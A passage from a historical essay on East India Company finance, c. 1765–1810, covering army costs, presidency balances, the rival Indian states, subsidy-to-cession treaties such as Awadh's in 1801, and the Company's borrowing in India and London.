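Regular pay had to continue in peacetime. The Dutch traveller J. S. Stavorinus saw the danger early, and thought that if the English ever lost their power in Bengal, the cause would probably be the heavy expense of so large a military establishment. Roy argues that these commitments made the Company plan its army for the long term instead of raising troops for each battle, and that it enlarged the army more out of immediate fear of the Indian powers than by design. In the feedback loop, the cost of holding a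 province became a fixed charge that the Company had to find revenue to cover every year.

### Bengal's money in Madras and Bombay

Bengal's surplus mattered so much because the other presidencies had little or none. Dutt's figures for 1792–93, the first year of peace after a war with Mysore, show the difference:

| Presidency | Revenue | Spending | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengal | £5.51 million | £3.87 million | +£1.64 million |
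| Madras | £2.48 million | £2.22 million | +£0.25 million |
| Bombay | £0.24 million | £0.91 million | −£0.67 million |

Bengal had finally produced almost exactly the surplus Clive had promised twenty-seven years earlier, though from a much larger revenue. Bombay spent nearly four times what it collected, so most of the money for its garrison had to come from elsewhere. Madras collected only slightly more than it spent, and another war in the south could easily have put it in deficit.

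Bombay was poor because it had little land. Its gross revenue rose thirty-fold between 1787–88 and 1857–58, according to Nogues-Marco, while Bengal's only tripled, and most of Bombay's growth came from conquest. Before those conquests, Bombay had an army mainly because Bengal could pay for it. In partial return, Bombay's merchants and labour contractors could find carpenters, smiths and food for an army at short notice, and its port could bring in Bengal rice for the troops.

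### The rival states

Nearly everyone in eighteenth-century India was trying to turn land revenue into soldiers, but by Roy's test, a revenue that grows while the state goes on fighting, only the Company succeeded. The share of revenue that states spent on their armies does little to distinguish the Company from the others. The yield of their land differs more:

| State | Military spending as a share of revenue | Revenue per square mile |
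|---|---|---|
| Company | 81% (three presidencies, 1796–97) | £52 (Bengal, 1795) |
| Peshwa's lands | 80% (about 1780) | £33 (1800) |
| Awadh | 74% (1784–92) | £24 (1781) |
| Mysore | 40–80% (1799) | £14 (1799, after annexation) |

The 81 percent is an average for the three presidencies. Nogues-Marco's totals for the following year give a military share of 56 percent of gross revenue, or 70 percent of net. If Roy averaged the three presidencies without weighting them by size, Bombay, which spent far more than it earned, would explain much of the gap. The Awadh figure is also unusual because it consists entirely of what the nawab paid the Company for his defence.

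Over time, the states diverged much more. Roy puts the revenue of all Indian states at £38 million in the last years of the emperor Aurangzeb, who died in 1707, and at £14–21 million in 1800. Some of that fall reflects land that the Company had taken, but the Company's own revenue in 1800 was only £8 million. The total for all India, including the Company, had dropped by at least £9 million, so a good deal of money that had once reached a treasury no longer did, or stayed with the men who collected it. However, the Mughal total may be too high, because Mughal collectors usually brought in less than the official demand.

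The Company had about 3,000 men at the Battle of Plassey in 1757 and 153,000 in its whole standing army in 1808, so comparing the two figures exaggerates the army's growth. The Marathas sent about 80,000 men into Bengal in 1742. They had 70,000 at Panipat in 1761, where an Afghan-led coalition defeated them, and 50,000 at Assaye in 1803. Roy thinks the Marathas could never bring more than a third of their total strength to one battle, which implies they had at least 150,000 men in 1803, about as many as the Company had in 1808. The Marathas still had the soldiers, but they had great difficulty getting them to the same place under one commander.

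### How the rivals gave away their tax base

The Maratha state had its own feedback loop. In its homeland in western Maharashtra, the Peshwa granted land to military chiefs, who used the income to keep troops. In conquered territory further out, commanders ran outposts that had to support themselves. They threatened the existing landlords into paying and sent part of the money home as tribute, which supported the homeland. Roy estimates that half or less of the cash entering the Peshwa's treasury came from land revenue.

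This saved the Peshwa from having to find money for wages, but it was a costly way to pay for war. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a ruler collects 1,000,000 a year and pays for each of five campaigns by granting a commander a district worth 100,000. After the fifth campaign he has half his revenue left. If the wars have won him nothing, he can recover the districts only by fighting his own commanders. A ruler who paid wages could discharge the men and keep the land. The grants therefore worked only while new conquests replaced what the ruler gave away.

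Maratha conquests largely stopped after the battle of Panipat. In the 1760s, debt service alone took about a third of the Peshwa's net income. Just before the Company took over, his revenue was down to £1.6 million, two-fifths of its 1765 level. Chiefs withheld tribute even before the Company took any of their territory. One British officer reported that the Peshwa could no longer collect his instalments of revenue, and that his landholders in the south paid him little or nothing.

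Paying soldiers through their commanders also made the armies worse. A chief who paid his own men expected plunder in return, so how hard he fought depended on what he could gain. When a battle began to go badly, contingents left to save themselves, which made defeat more likely. Rulers who lost land and revenue also relied more on irregulars, who owned their horses and weapons and got no compensation for losing them. These men were useful for raids and pursuit but had good reason to avoid heavy fighting against disciplined infantry.

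Mysore is a harder case for Roy. Haidar Ali's revenue was about £0.8 million in 1770, and by 1792 conquests had raised his son Tipu Sultan's revenue to £2.8 million. Mysore's revenue grew faster than the Company's in those years, even while Mysore was fighting. Roy argues that this growth depended too heavily on new territory and on money from tributary kings, which was very hard to extract. Tipu saw the problem and issued detailed regulations to make the state deal directly with cultivators. But he had to carry them out through village officers with hereditary posts and rent-free land, whom he could not remove and did not trust. Some historians read the regulations as evidence of a real transformation, while Roy thinks their effect can only be guessed at. Mysore's revenue collapsed only after the Company and its allies had defeated Tipu and divided his lands, so nobody can tell whether his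 reforms would have lasted.

In 1793 the Company gave zamindars ownership of land but kept the tax on it. It used the tax to pay soldiers who answered to its own officers.

### Rich land or better institutions

Roy argues that the Company succeeded because it held the best land and because it changed the state's relationship with the men who stood between the state and the peasant.

The case for land rests on revenue per square mile. The figures above mix land revenue with tribute, salt and opium, but the gap remains after a rough correction. Bengal's land revenue of about £3.3 million, spread over 110,000 square miles, is £30 a square mile. Taking half or less of the Peshwa's £33 gives at most about £17. An 1853 pamphlet, a single source covering the whole country, gives £72 for Bengal and £75 for the North-Western Provinces, against £38 for Madras and Bombay, £19 for Hyderabad and £4 for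 Berar. Roy infers that the states of the dry interior could never have sustained their contest with the Company. The Company's location also gave it military advantages. The Bengal army had almost a monopoly of saltpetre, the main ingredient of gunpowder, and the three ports could cast better cannon than the Company's enemies could.

But the nawabs of Bengal had held the same fields, and their revenue was no higher in the 1760s than sixty years before. Awadh, also on the Ganges plain, collected £24 a square mile in 1781, less than the Peshwa collected from much poorer land. Its rulers had lost control over their local agents and depended on the Company for defence. The timing also points to the importance of institutions. The Company already held Bengal when it suffered several setbacks in the 1770s, and it won the decisive wars only from the 1790s, after it had gained firmer control of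 the revenue. This evidence is suggestive at best, since other things changed in those twenty years, including the Company's enemies.

Roy connects the institutional change to the Company's position as an outsider. It had no clan or old comrades to reward with land, and its officials came from Europe, where states had already learned to centralise their finances for war. In the dry parts of the south, however, the Company left many local magnates in place, since removing them would have cost much and yielded little. Rich land brought in enough revenue to justify paying for courts, collectors and police, but poor land often did not. The Company's institutions therefore seem to have needed good land to work, but they explain why it succeeded in Bengal where the nawabs had failed.

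The data on the Indian states are too weak to show how much each cause contributed. Richards (2011), in *The Finances of the East India Company in India, c. 1766-1859*, compiled long series of tables on the Company from papers printed for Parliament. For the Company's rivals, Roy has to assemble figures from travellers, British officers and later historians. The Peshwa's revenue for 1780 is an estimate based on impressions, and the size of the later Bombay presidency stands in for the size of his territory because there is no better figure. Mysore's military spending is calculated from assumed wages, and the figure for Hyderabad in 1800 comes from about 1830. Roy suggests that the missing accounts support the argument, because a state without firm control of its revenue would not have kept good books. That may be true, but the conquerors also had little reason to preserve the books of the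 states they replaced.

The most awkward evidence is a pair of estimates that put total Maratha revenue at £12 million in 1792 and £16 million in 1800. Roy rejects them as hugely exaggerated, probably with good reason. If they were even roughly right, the Marathas would have had a larger income than the Company just before the war of 1803, and the small share their rulers controlled would explain their defeat much better than the size of their total revenue.

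## How armies brought in more revenue

In 1809–10 the Company collected £16.46 million in India, of which £7.89 million came from lands and payments it had gained since 1790. Its armies brought in this money in two ways. The Company could defeat a ruler and annex his territory, or it could station troops with a friendly ruler for a fixed yearly subsidy and take districts from him when he could no longer pay. More than half of the £7.89 million came from friendly rulers.

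### Land taken in war

Tipu Sultan of Mysore lost a war to the Company, the Nizam of Hyderabad and the Marathas in 1792, and surrendered half his territory to them. The Company's share included Calicut on the west coast and the inland districts of Baramahal and Dindigul. Tipu died in the next war, in 1799, and the Company took several more districts and the capital, Seringapatam. It gave what remained to the old ruling family, whose raja agreed to pay seven lakh pagodas a year, or £280,000, for the defence of his kingdom. The Nizam, an ally in both wars, also received a share of Tipu's land. In October 1800 he gave it to the Company to free himself from the subsidy he owed, and the Company enlarged the force it kept with him.

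The Company therefore ended up with its own share of Mysore, its ally's share and a yearly payment from the raja. These came to £2.23 million in 1809–10, or £1.88 million after local charges, according to the accounts in the Journal of the House of Lords.

In the Maratha war of 1803 the Company won Delhi, Agra, Cuttack and the port of Broach. It returned Gwalior, which it had also taken, to Scindia in 1805. In 1806 it gave back most of the other land that the raja of Berar had surrendered along with Cuttack.

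Within a year, the Peshwa lost land first by ceding it and then by war. In June 1817 he ceded his remaining territory in Gujarat, the northern Konkan coast and the fort of Ahmednagar, among other places, to pay for a larger Company force. In November he went to war with the Company and lost the rest, part of which the Company set aside for a restored raja at Satara. Net receipts from the Maratha lands rose from £1.32 million in 1816–17 to £2.27 million in 1821–22. Districts in central India that the Company gained in the same war brought in another £0.47 million.

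### From subsidy to cession

A ruler who took Company troops owed the same subsidy every year, but he paid it from land revenue, which varied with the harvest and which he shared with his collectors. When he fell short he went into arrears, and if he borrowed to clear them he owed interest as well as the next year's subsidy. The Company had to pay its soldiers even when he did not pay, so it asked for security, and his best security was land.

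Several of the treaties included terms for repaying this debt. The Gaikwad of Baroda, a Maratha chief in Gujarat, assigned some districts to cover the cost of his Company force and pledged the revenue of others until he had paid off his debts. When the Company took over the Carnatic, it had to set aside a yearly sum for the private debts of earlier nawabs.

Five rulers exchanged subsidies for land, or for all their revenues, between 1799 and 1805. The table gives the 1809–10 receipts in millions of pounds:

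| Ruler | Treaty | What he gave up | Gross | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raja of Tanjore | 1799 | All his revenues, less an allowance | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| Nizam of Hyderabad | 1800 | His share of Mysore | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Nawab of the Carnatic | 1801 | All his revenues, less up to a fifth of the net | 1.21 | 0.83 |
| Nawab of Awadh | 1801 | About half his kingdom | 1.97 | 1.57 |
| Gaikwad of Baroda | 1805 | Districts around the Gulf of Cambay | 0.16 | 0.12 |

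Together these cessions brought in £4.47 million gross, or 57 percent of what the Company received from all its gains since 1790. The true share is somewhat higher, because the accounts list Bundelkhand, which the Peshwa ceded in 1802 to pay for troops, among the Maratha conquests. But cession and conquest were not fully separate. The Nizam ceded land that the allied armies had won from Tipu, and all these rulers had seen Tipu defeated.

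Some rulers paid for years without losing land. The raja of Travancore, at the southern tip of India, accepted three Company battalions in 1795 and agreed that the Company could occupy part of his country if he defaulted. Disturbances interrupted the payments for a time, but from 1808 he generally paid punctually and kept his state. The raja of Mysore also paid his £280,000.

The size of the burden does not explain the difference. Roy puts the revenue of the restored Mysore kingdom at about £0.41 million in 1799, so the subsidy would have taken two-thirds of it. Whether the sum stayed the same does seem to matter. Mysore's payment was still £280,000 in the 1820s, and Travancore's hardly changed after 1813, whereas the nawab of Awadh had to pay more under almost every new agreement.

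### Awadh, 1765–1801

Awadh lay between the Company's Bengal territories and the Marathas. In 1765 its nawab made a defensive alliance with the Company and agreed to pay the extra cost of any troops it sent him. The later agreements appear in the charges that the MP James Paull laid before the House of Commons in 1806 against Wellesley, governor-general from 1798 to 1805. Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, prints the charges in full. Paull was hostile to Wellesley, but his case rests on the treaties, which he quotes at length. The sums are in lakhs of rupees a year, and those for 1773 to 1781 are monthly rates multiplied by twelve.

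| Year | Governor-general | Yearly sum | What it paid for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1773 | Hastings | 25.2 | One brigade, while it served the nawab |
| 1775 | Hastings | 31.2 | One brigade |
| 1781 | Hastings | 34.2 | The brigade and a regiment to guard the Company's agent |
| 1787 | Cornwallis | 50 | The brigades, the agent's office and various pensions |
| 1797 | Shore | up to 55.5 | The same, with two more cavalry regiments |
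| 1798 | Shore | 76 | At least 10,000 men, and the pensions |

In the treaty of 1773 the Company agreed that beyond the brigade's cost "no more shall, on any account, be demanded". When the nawab died two years later, the Company charged his son, Asaf-ud-Daula, more for the brigade and swore to ask for nothing new. By 1781 it was also billing him for a temporary brigade, three cavalry regiments and a number of officers. He said he could not pay for these additions, and Hastings agreed to withdraw them.

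The relief seems to have been small. The historian James Mill, in a passage quoted on the website book excerptise, reports that Cornwallis declared the Company had extorted 34 lakh a year from the nawab for nine years. In 1787 Cornwallis fixed the payment at 50 lakh, wrote off some of the arrears and promised to leave the government of Awadh alone. This arrangement lasted ten years.

Asaf-ud-Daula died in 1797. The Company deposed his successor and in January 1798 enthroned Asaf-ud-Daula's brother, Saadat Ali, who a month later signed a treaty raising the subsidy to 76 lakh. He also owed 12 lakh for the expense of putting him on the throne, and he would give security if he fell into arrears. If the Company found it necessary to keep more than 13,000 men in Awadh, he would pay the difference, so the Company could increase his bill by sending more troops.

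Paull converts the subsidy of 76 lakh to £950,000, which is £73 a man for a force of 13,000 or £95 a man for 10,000. Ten years later, the Company's whole army cost about £50 a man. The subsidy also covered pensions, and the force included European troops, who probably cost more, so the difference was not all profit. But the Company was probably making money on the arrangement before it took any land.

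### How heavy was the burden?

Roy calculates that the tribute took 74 percent of Awadh's revenue by dividing the average payment for 1786–92 by the average revenue for 1784–89, both from a pamphlet of about 1793. At that share, with the subsidy at 50 lakh, revenue would be about 68 lakh, or £0.8 million at Paull's rate, which is close to Roy's estimate for 1801.

That is hard to reconcile with the Company's accounts, in which the ceded half of Awadh alone yielded £1.97 million in 1809–10. The Company had raised the land tax there by about a quarter, but without that increase the yield would still have been about £1.6 million, twice what the 74 percent figure implies for the whole kingdom. Roy's area for Awadh also looks wrong. He gives 29,000 square miles for 1781, 1801 and 1853, although the nawab gave up about half the kingdom in 1801. Paull describes the undivided state as somewhat larger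 than England and Wales, which together cover about twice the area Roy gives. So Roy's figure of £24 a square mile for 1781 is doubtful too.

The most likely reason for the revenue gap is that the two sources count different things. According to Paull, the nawab leased the right to collect taxes each year to about twenty large revenue farmers, two of whom together held more than half the country. Much of what villagers paid probably never reached the treasury. If so, the Company was taking about three-quarters of the nawab's own income but a much smaller share of his subjects' taxes. The nawab could pay only from the money that reached him, so the 74 percent figure still explains why he was in trouble, but it doesn't show how much Awadh could have yielded to a government that controlled its tax collectors.

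Historians disagree about who was to blame for Awadh's bankruptcy. Basu (1943), in *Oudh and the East India Company, 1785-1801*, concludes that Awadh's fate was the inevitable result of a despotic government, and there is plenty of evidence of waste. The nawab, Asaf-ud-Daula, kept 1,200 elephants and 3,000 fine saddle horses that he never rode. Roy calls it an "induced bankruptcy" and thinks the English partly created the crisis. The two views are compatible up to 1797, but the nawab's extravagance cannot explain why the Company's demand tripled in twenty-five years.

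### The cession of 1801

Wellesley reached Bengal in May 1798. According to Basu, he exploited the fear of an Afghan invasion to demand that the nawab, Saadat Ali, reform his army, by which he meant replacing most of it with Company troops. Saadat Ali resisted and offered to abdicate, then rejected the abdication treaty Wellesley drafted. Wellesley sent an ultimatum, and the additional troops went in. They increased the nawab's bill, and when his finances came under strain, Wellesley demanded that he give up either the whole country or enough of it to pay for the army. Wellesley sent his brother Henry to Lucknow to get an agreement, and the nawab gave in in November 1801.

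Saadat Ali ceded districts on the eastern, southern and western sides of his kingdom in place of the subsidy and every other sum the Company claimed from him. The land had a revenue of perhaps £1.6 million, compared with a subsidy of £0.95 million and the cost of the extra troops. He also lost most of his own soldiers, which made him even less able to refuse the Company's next demand.

The ceded districts yielded £1.57 million net in 1809–10, but the Company had given up £0.95 million a year to get them, so it was only about £0.6 million better off. However, it had not fought a war for them and had no war loan to service, so they were an excellent bargain by the test of whether conquest pays for itself. The Company also controlled the revenue itself and could increase it.

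### Higher taxes on new land

The Company soon raised the land tax in the territory it had gained north-west of Benares, where officials called the districts from Awadh "ceded" and those from the Marathas "conquered". Nogues-Marco reports Mann's figures for both. For the first two years the Company asked the ceded districts for the same amount as the nawab had. Between 1803 and 1805 it raised the demand to 24 percent above the 1801 level. In the conquered provinces the land tax was 75 percent higher in 1805–08 than in 1803–04. Across the ceded and conquered territory together, the tax rose by more than 50 percent between 1803–04 and 1817–18.

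The 75 percent increase is probably overstated because it starts from a low figure. The Company won these provinces during 1803–04, when armies had been marching through them and the new government had barely started to collect revenue. The 24 percent increase is a better measure of how a change of government affected taxes, since Awadh changed hands without a war and the Company began from the nawab's own assessment.

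The conquered land was also much more expensive to run than the ceded districts. In 1809–10, according to the Journal of the House of Lords, local charges took up £0.77 million of the £1.38 million in revenue from Bengal's conquered provinces, or 56 percent, compared with only 20 percent in the neighboring ceded districts of Awadh. The accounts include no explanation for the difference.

The Company could not repeat the increase in the south. Its lands in the Carnatic and Tanjore, the lands it acquired from Mysore and the Nizam, and the Mysore subsidy together brought in £3.91 million in 1809–10 and £3.81 million in 1826–27. Judging by the Madras Revenue Board's 1817 estimate, the revenue demand there was probably already close to the limit.

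Villagers had very little income to tax. Nogues-Marco cites John Capper, a writer of the 1850s, on the district of Cawnpore, which Awadh had ceded in 1801. A cultivator there earned £5 a year and paid a quarter of it in land tax and another quarter in rent, which left £2 10s to cover farming costs and support a family. She calculates that farm labourers in Banda, in Bundelkhand, lived below subsistence in 1850. This evidence dates from half a century after the Company took over, so it cannot show what the first tax increases did, but it suggests there was little room for more.

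### One year's account

The full account for 1809–10 shows where all this revenue went. "Net revenue" here has its official meaning, the revenue left after the costs of the army and the civil government.

| 1809–10 | £ |
|---|---|
| Original possessions, gross | 8,570,737 |
| Subsidies and ceded and conquered countries, gross | 7,893,654 |
| **Total gross revenue** | **16,464,391** |
| Military charges | 7,873,041 |
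| Buildings and fortifications | 231,241 |
| Civil, revenue, judicial and marine charges | 3,545,499 |
| Local charges of the ceded and conquered countries | 2,125,796 |
| **Total charges** | **13,775,577** |
| **Net revenue** | **2,688,814** |
| Net cost of Bencoolen (Sumatra) and Prince of Wales Island (Penang) | 119,540 |
| Interest on debts | 2,159,019 |
| **Surplus in India** | **410,255** |

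The surplus was 2.5 percent of gross revenue, and the Company's other expenses exceeded it. The island of St Helena cost £83,821, and payments in England, including military stores, came to £1.23 million. The India Board reported a final deficit of £730,791, although its own columns add up to £906,133.

The "original possessions" include Benares, which had belonged to Awadh until 1775 and yielded £570,486. With Benares included, land that had once belonged to the nawab produced £2.54 million, or 15 percent of everything the Company collected in India.

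Of the three presidencies, Bengal had a surplus of £1.72 million after interest and Madras one of £0.19 million, while Bombay had a deficit of £1.38 million. Madras had changed most. Its original possessions yielded £1.39 million, less than half the cost of its army, but its new lands and subsidies added £4.12 million. Bombay's conquests in Gujarat were still small, and its army cost nearly twice its total revenue. Bengal's surplus was still paying for Bombay, as it had in the 1790s.

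### Did the new land pay for the army?

After local charges, the new lands and subsidies brought in £5.77 million, or 73 percent of the army's cost. This overstates the net gain from conquest, because the local charges exclude the cost of military occupation. Many of the soldiers were there to hold the new land, and the Company would have needed fewer of them without it.

Nogues-Marco's figures allow a comparison with 1792–93, the first year after the Company's gains from Mysore began. The sums are in millions of pounds:

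| | 1792–93 | 1807–08 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue after collection costs and allowances | 6.83 | 12.91 | +6.08 |
| Military charges | 3.49 | 7.64 | +4.14 |
| Other charges | 1.13 | 3.27 | +2.14 |
| Surplus | 2.21 | 2.01 | −0.20 |

In these fifteen years the Company gained most of Mysore, the Carnatic, half of Awadh and the country around Delhi. Its revenue nearly doubled, and the increase more than covered the additional cost of the army. But the other costs of government also rose, and the surplus shrank slightly. The surplus also seems to leave out interest on the debt, because Nogues-Marco's figure for 1817–18, £2,460,301, exactly matches the House of Lords figure before interest.

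A comparison of two years cannot separate the cost of holding new land from other reasons for a bigger army. For that one has to guess what the Company would have spent on soldiers in 1809–10 without its gains. One possible guess is the £3.49 million it spent in 1792–93, a year of peace. Another is the £4.61 million it spent in 1797–98, when Tipu was still a threat and Britain was at war with France. Either way, the Company would still have received its old subsidy from Awadh, so that has to come off the gain too. In millions of pounds, the results are:

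| | Army as in 1792–93 | Army as in 1797–98 |
|---|---|---|
| Receipts from the new lands and subsidies, after local charges | 5.77 | 5.77 |
| Extra cost of the army | −4.38 | −3.26 |
| Awadh's old subsidy | −0.60 | −0.67 |
| Left over | 0.79 | 1.84 |

The calculation is rough. It leaves out the old subsidies from the Carnatic, Tanjore and Hyderabad, which would reduce the surplus. It also assigns the new lands none of the cost of general civil government, but the whole increase in army costs.

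This last assumption is probably too harsh. Without its wars the Company would still have had Tipu and the Marathas on its borders, and it might have needed a larger army than in 1797–98 just to defend Bengal and Madras. But after civil costs, and before any interest, revenue from the original possessions left only about £4.7 million a year to spend on soldiers.

But there is little sign that removing an enemy saved money in Madras, where the saving should have been largest. By Dutt's figures, the whole government of Madras cost £2.22 million in 1792–93. In 1809–10 its army alone cost £3.15 million, although Tipu, its most dangerous enemy, had been dead for ten years. Some of those troops protected the Nizam and the raja of Mysore under the treaties that had brought in the money, and the Company could not disband them without breaking the treaties.

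On either guess, then, the new lands brought in more than the soldiers who held them cost. Whether they also paid for the wars that won them depends on how much of the £2.16 million of interest came from those wars. With an army like that of 1792–93, the new lands lost money if the share was more than about 36 percent. With one like that of 1797–98, they lost money if it was more than about 85 percent.

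## Debt as a means of war and a reason to annex

In 1809–10 the Company spent £2.16 million of the £16.5 million it collected in India on interest. It had borrowed to pay for armies and also to buy goods to sell in London, and the accounts do not show which loans paid for which.

### Why revenue was not enough

Soldiers needed pay every month, but land revenue came in with the harvests. In March 1785 John Macpherson, the acting governor-general, told the directors that the season of heavy collections was over, that Madras and Bombay were pressing for money, and that the Company owed its army more than fifty lakh rupees, about half a million pounds. Macpherson gave the troops the cash in the treasury and issued certificates paying 8 percent interest to cover the shortage of coin (Banerjea 1928, *Indian Finance in the Days of the Company*).

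Conquest made the delay longer. The Company had to pay for a campaign at once, while a new province could take several years to reach its full revenue, as the districts around Delhi did after 1803. Bengal's surplus might have covered the gap, but the other presidencies used it up. Between 1792 and 1809 Bengal earned £27.4 million more than it spent, including interest. Madras overspent by £11.2 million, Bombay by £18.4 million, and the settlements at Bencoolen and Penang by another £2.8 million, leaving a shortfall of about £5 million over seventeen years. Madras had a surplus in only two of those years, when Tipu Sultan was paying the indemnity for his defeat in 1792.

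The shortage was worst in wartime. In 1780, during a war with Mysore, the commander-in-chief, Eyre Coote, found the Madras treasury empty. He estimated that he needed more than seven lakh rupees a month, all of which would have to come from Bengal.

### The crisis of 1772–73

The Company had overspent on war even before it gained the diwani. Mann puts its military spending between 1754 and 1766 at £8.5 million, against revenues of £6.3 million. Bengal was supposed to close this gap. Banerjea's figures for the three presidencies, in thousands of pounds, show how briefly it did so:

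| Year | Bengal | Madras and Bombay | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1765–66 | +471 | −258 | +213 |
| 1766–67 | +1,276 | −369 | +907 |
| 1767–68 | +964 | −410 | +554 |
| 1768–69 | +829 | −739 | +90 |
| 1769–70 | +366 | −413 | −47 |
| 1770–71 | +278 | −339 | −61 |

From 1768 to 1771 the Company's Indian governments made no surplus overall. Yet the Company kept buying Indian goods out of revenue, and from 1767 it also had to pay the British government £400,000 a year for the right to keep its territories. By 1769 its London warehouses held £2.8 million of unsold goods. Calcutta covered part of its shortage with bills of exchange, which the directors had to pay in London.

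Adam Smith describes the Company's financial crisis in the account of chartered companies that he added to *The Wealth of Nations* in 1784. By 1773 the Company was behind on its payments to the Treasury and its customs duties. It also owed a large sum to the Bank of England and more than £1.2 million on bills from India. It cut its dividend to 6 percent and asked the government for a loan of £1.4 million to avoid bankruptcy. Smith blamed the Company's employees, who he said had used its growing fortune as a pretext for greater extravagance and a cover for greater dishonesty.

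Smith's charge depends partly on an account that reached London in 1768, which put the clear revenue of the new territories, after military costs, at just over £2 million a year. The table shows far less. Much of the money that Smith thought the Company's servants had squandered had gone to armies and garrisons in three presidencies. The servants may still have been guilty, since any fraud and waste of theirs would be hidden in the military spending.

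In Calcutta the debt kept rising, from £1.6 million in 1771–72 to £2.1 million in 1773–74 (converting current rupees at ten to the pound), then fell to about £1 million by 1776–77. Warren Hastings, who took charge in April 1772, later boasted that he had cleared the whole debt in less than two years, which is inconsistent with these figures. He met the Company's first great debt crisis mostly with money from sources other than Bengal's land revenue. He halved the nawab's allowance, stopped the emperor's tribute, and sold the districts of Corah and Allahabad for fifty lakh rupees to the ruler of Awadh, who agreed to pay another forty lakh for the Company's help in destroying his neighbours, the Rohillas.

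### Who lent the money

Roy reports that the Company raised 90 percent of its war finance in India, but most of the lenders were not Indian. According to Banerjea, the Company's European servants and English merchants held the bulk of the Indian debt in the eighteenth century. Hastings wrote in 1786 that the government's credit had never reached beyond them, except to "a very few" old Hindu families of Calcutta. Even at the end of Company rule, Indians held only about a third of the debt raised in India.

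This seems to conflict with Outlook India's *Seths Underwrote The Company Raj*, in which the historian William Dalrymple argues that Indian bankers made the conquest possible. The Jagat Seths, who managed Bengal's revenues for its nawabs, lent the Company an average of 400,000 rupees a year between 1718 and 1730. In the later wars, banking houses from Benares and Patna drew bills on Bombay, Surat and Mysore, made large cash loans, and sent agents to travel with the army and supply its paymasters. Two Benares firms asked the Company to promise them preference in supplying the troops.

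The two accounts probably describe different kinds of credit. A European official with savings could hold a bond for years, while a banker advanced cash for a short time, or moved it across India, for a fee or a discount. Such advances might hardly appear in a list of bondholders, but an army in the Deccan could not spend a bond registered in Calcutta and needed someone nearby to exchange the Company's promise to pay for coin.

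The Company borrowed at high interest rates in India, paying between 6 and 12 percent in the late eighteenth century, depending on how short of money it was. It offered 11½ percent in 1800–01, the highest rate of the nineteenth century, and 10 percent in 1801–02 and again in 1805–06.

### Why lenders preferred the Company

A loan to an eighteenth-century ruler was risky because no court could make him repay it. Dalrymple writes that Siraj ud-Daula, the young nawab of Bengal, demanded thirty million rupees from the head of the Jagat Seth banking house and struck him when the banker said it was impossible. The family then helped organise the plot that brought Clive to Plassey.

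The Company could offer lenders a reputation for paying its debts and, as security, the largest revenue surplus in India. Dalrymple puts that surplus at 25 million rupees a year from Bengal by the end of the century, against the 1.2 million that the Maratha chief Scindia could raise from Malwa. The comparison understates Scindia's resources, since he had other lands, and 25 million rupees is well above the £1.64 million that Bengal had to spare in 1792–93. But even £1.64 million was far more than any rival could offer.

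Land revenue was particularly good security for loans because it recurred. The Permanent Settlement had made Bengal's payments steady, and the law required interest to be paid before anything except the army. A lender to a Maratha ruler had a much weaker claim. Roy estimates that loans supplied perhaps a quarter of all Maratha revenue in 1763–65. During the wars against the Company, the Maratha states raised money by mortgaging the right to make land grants, so they were pledging the income they would need to repay their loans.

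The Company's credit was still imperfect. In July 1801 Henry St George Tucker, the accountant-general of Bengal, complained to Wellesley that the value of government securities could change suddenly, and that in an emergency the government was at the mercy of whoever had capital. He proposed a bank. The Bank of Calcutta opened in 1806 with a capital of fifty lakh rupees, a fifth of it from the government, and became the Bank of Bengal in 1809. Its charter let it lend the government no more than five lakh, too little to keep Coote's army in the field for a month. The bank was more useful for making it easier to borrow money in Calcutta generally.

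### The cheaper money in London

Borrowing in England cost half as much as borrowing in India, but Parliament limited the bonds the Company could issue in Britain. The Company's governments in India could borrow without Parliament's permission, and Banerjea suggests this may be why the Indian debt grew so much faster.

By 1785 the Company owed about £8 million in India. Mann cites a 1784 report that put the bonded debt at just over £4 million and the yearly interest, at 9 percent, at £711,248. That much interest implies a debt of nearly £8 million, so the two figures evidently cover different things. At the English rate of 5 percent, interest on £8 million would have been about £400,000. Henry Dundas, at the Board of Control, tried to move the debt to London. He wanted the Company's creditors to exchange their Indian claims for bills on London, which the Company would pay off from the profits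 of a larger tea trade. The Board expected to finish by the end of 1793.

The creditors had little reason to agree, because they would have given up a high rate of interest for a low one, at an exchange rate that favoured the Company. Nathaniel Smith, the Company's deputy chairman, warned that the plan would work only if India stayed at peace. New loans had nearly stopped the transfers by 1791, and the wars of Wellesley's time ended the plan. In April 1799 the directors, with Dundas's consent, ordered Calcutta to raise money in India so that the Company could keep buying goods for the China trade.

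James Mill's figures, which Banerjea reprints, fit Roy's 90 percent. Between 1793 and 1805, the Company's debt in England fell from about £8 million to £6 million, while its debt in India rose from about £8 million to £25.6 million. All the additional borrowing was at the higher rate.

### Wellesley's loans

The Company was short of money before Wellesley went to war. In June 1798, a month after he reached Bengal, he forecast a deficit of 21.4 million sicca rupees for the year, more than £2 million. He thought the main cause was trade. In the previous two years the three presidencies had spent almost £5 million on cargoes and commercial charges, far more than they could afford. He also listed larger civil and military establishments, the cost of winning and keeping conquests, a planned expedition against Manila and the high rate of interest. He expected most of the extra spending to be permanent.

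Wellesley's remedies were conventional. He raised a loan, asked the directors to send fifty lakh rupees' worth of silver a year, and appointed a committee to look for economies and new taxes. The Permanent Settlement had fixed the land tax in Bengal, so the committee turned to customs, stamps and spirits. He warned against "improvident" economy, which he thought would cost more in the end.

The wars with Tipu and the Marathas followed. Dalrymple says the army grew from 115,000 to 155,000 men within a few years. Some of the new men were officers and soldiers of the Maratha princes whom Wellesley had encouraged to desert, and the Company then had to pay them. The accounts were in deficit by £2.7 million over the five years to 1801–02. After one year of surplus they were in deficit again, by £1.4 million in 1803–04, £1.5 million in 1804–05 and £2.3 million in 1805–06. The largest deficit, £3.2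 million in 1806–07, came after the fighting had stopped.

The Company's interest-bearing debt in India rose from £10 million in 1799 to £21 million in 1805. Its total debt, including unpaid salaries and deposits, grew from £12.8 million in 1799 to £28.5 million in 1806 and £30.9 million in 1809. Dalrymple takes this borrowing as proof that Wellesley had "no problem paying" for his army, but Wellesley found lenders only by offering more than 10 percent interest, and in 1805 the Company was still behind with its soldiers' pay.

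The wars did not absorb all of the borrowed money either. Banerjea, citing the Commons Select Committee of 1810, says the debt grew by £21.7 million between April 1792 and April 1809. The Indian accounts, which included the army and the interest, fell short by only about £5 million over the same years. Most of the rest must have gone on goods for London, payments in England, or into the cash, stores and other assets that the Company held in India. The Journal of the House of Lords values those assets at £20 million in 1809. That valuation is not very reliable, since the India Board's figure for the territorial assets fell by more than £6 million between 1814 and 1815.

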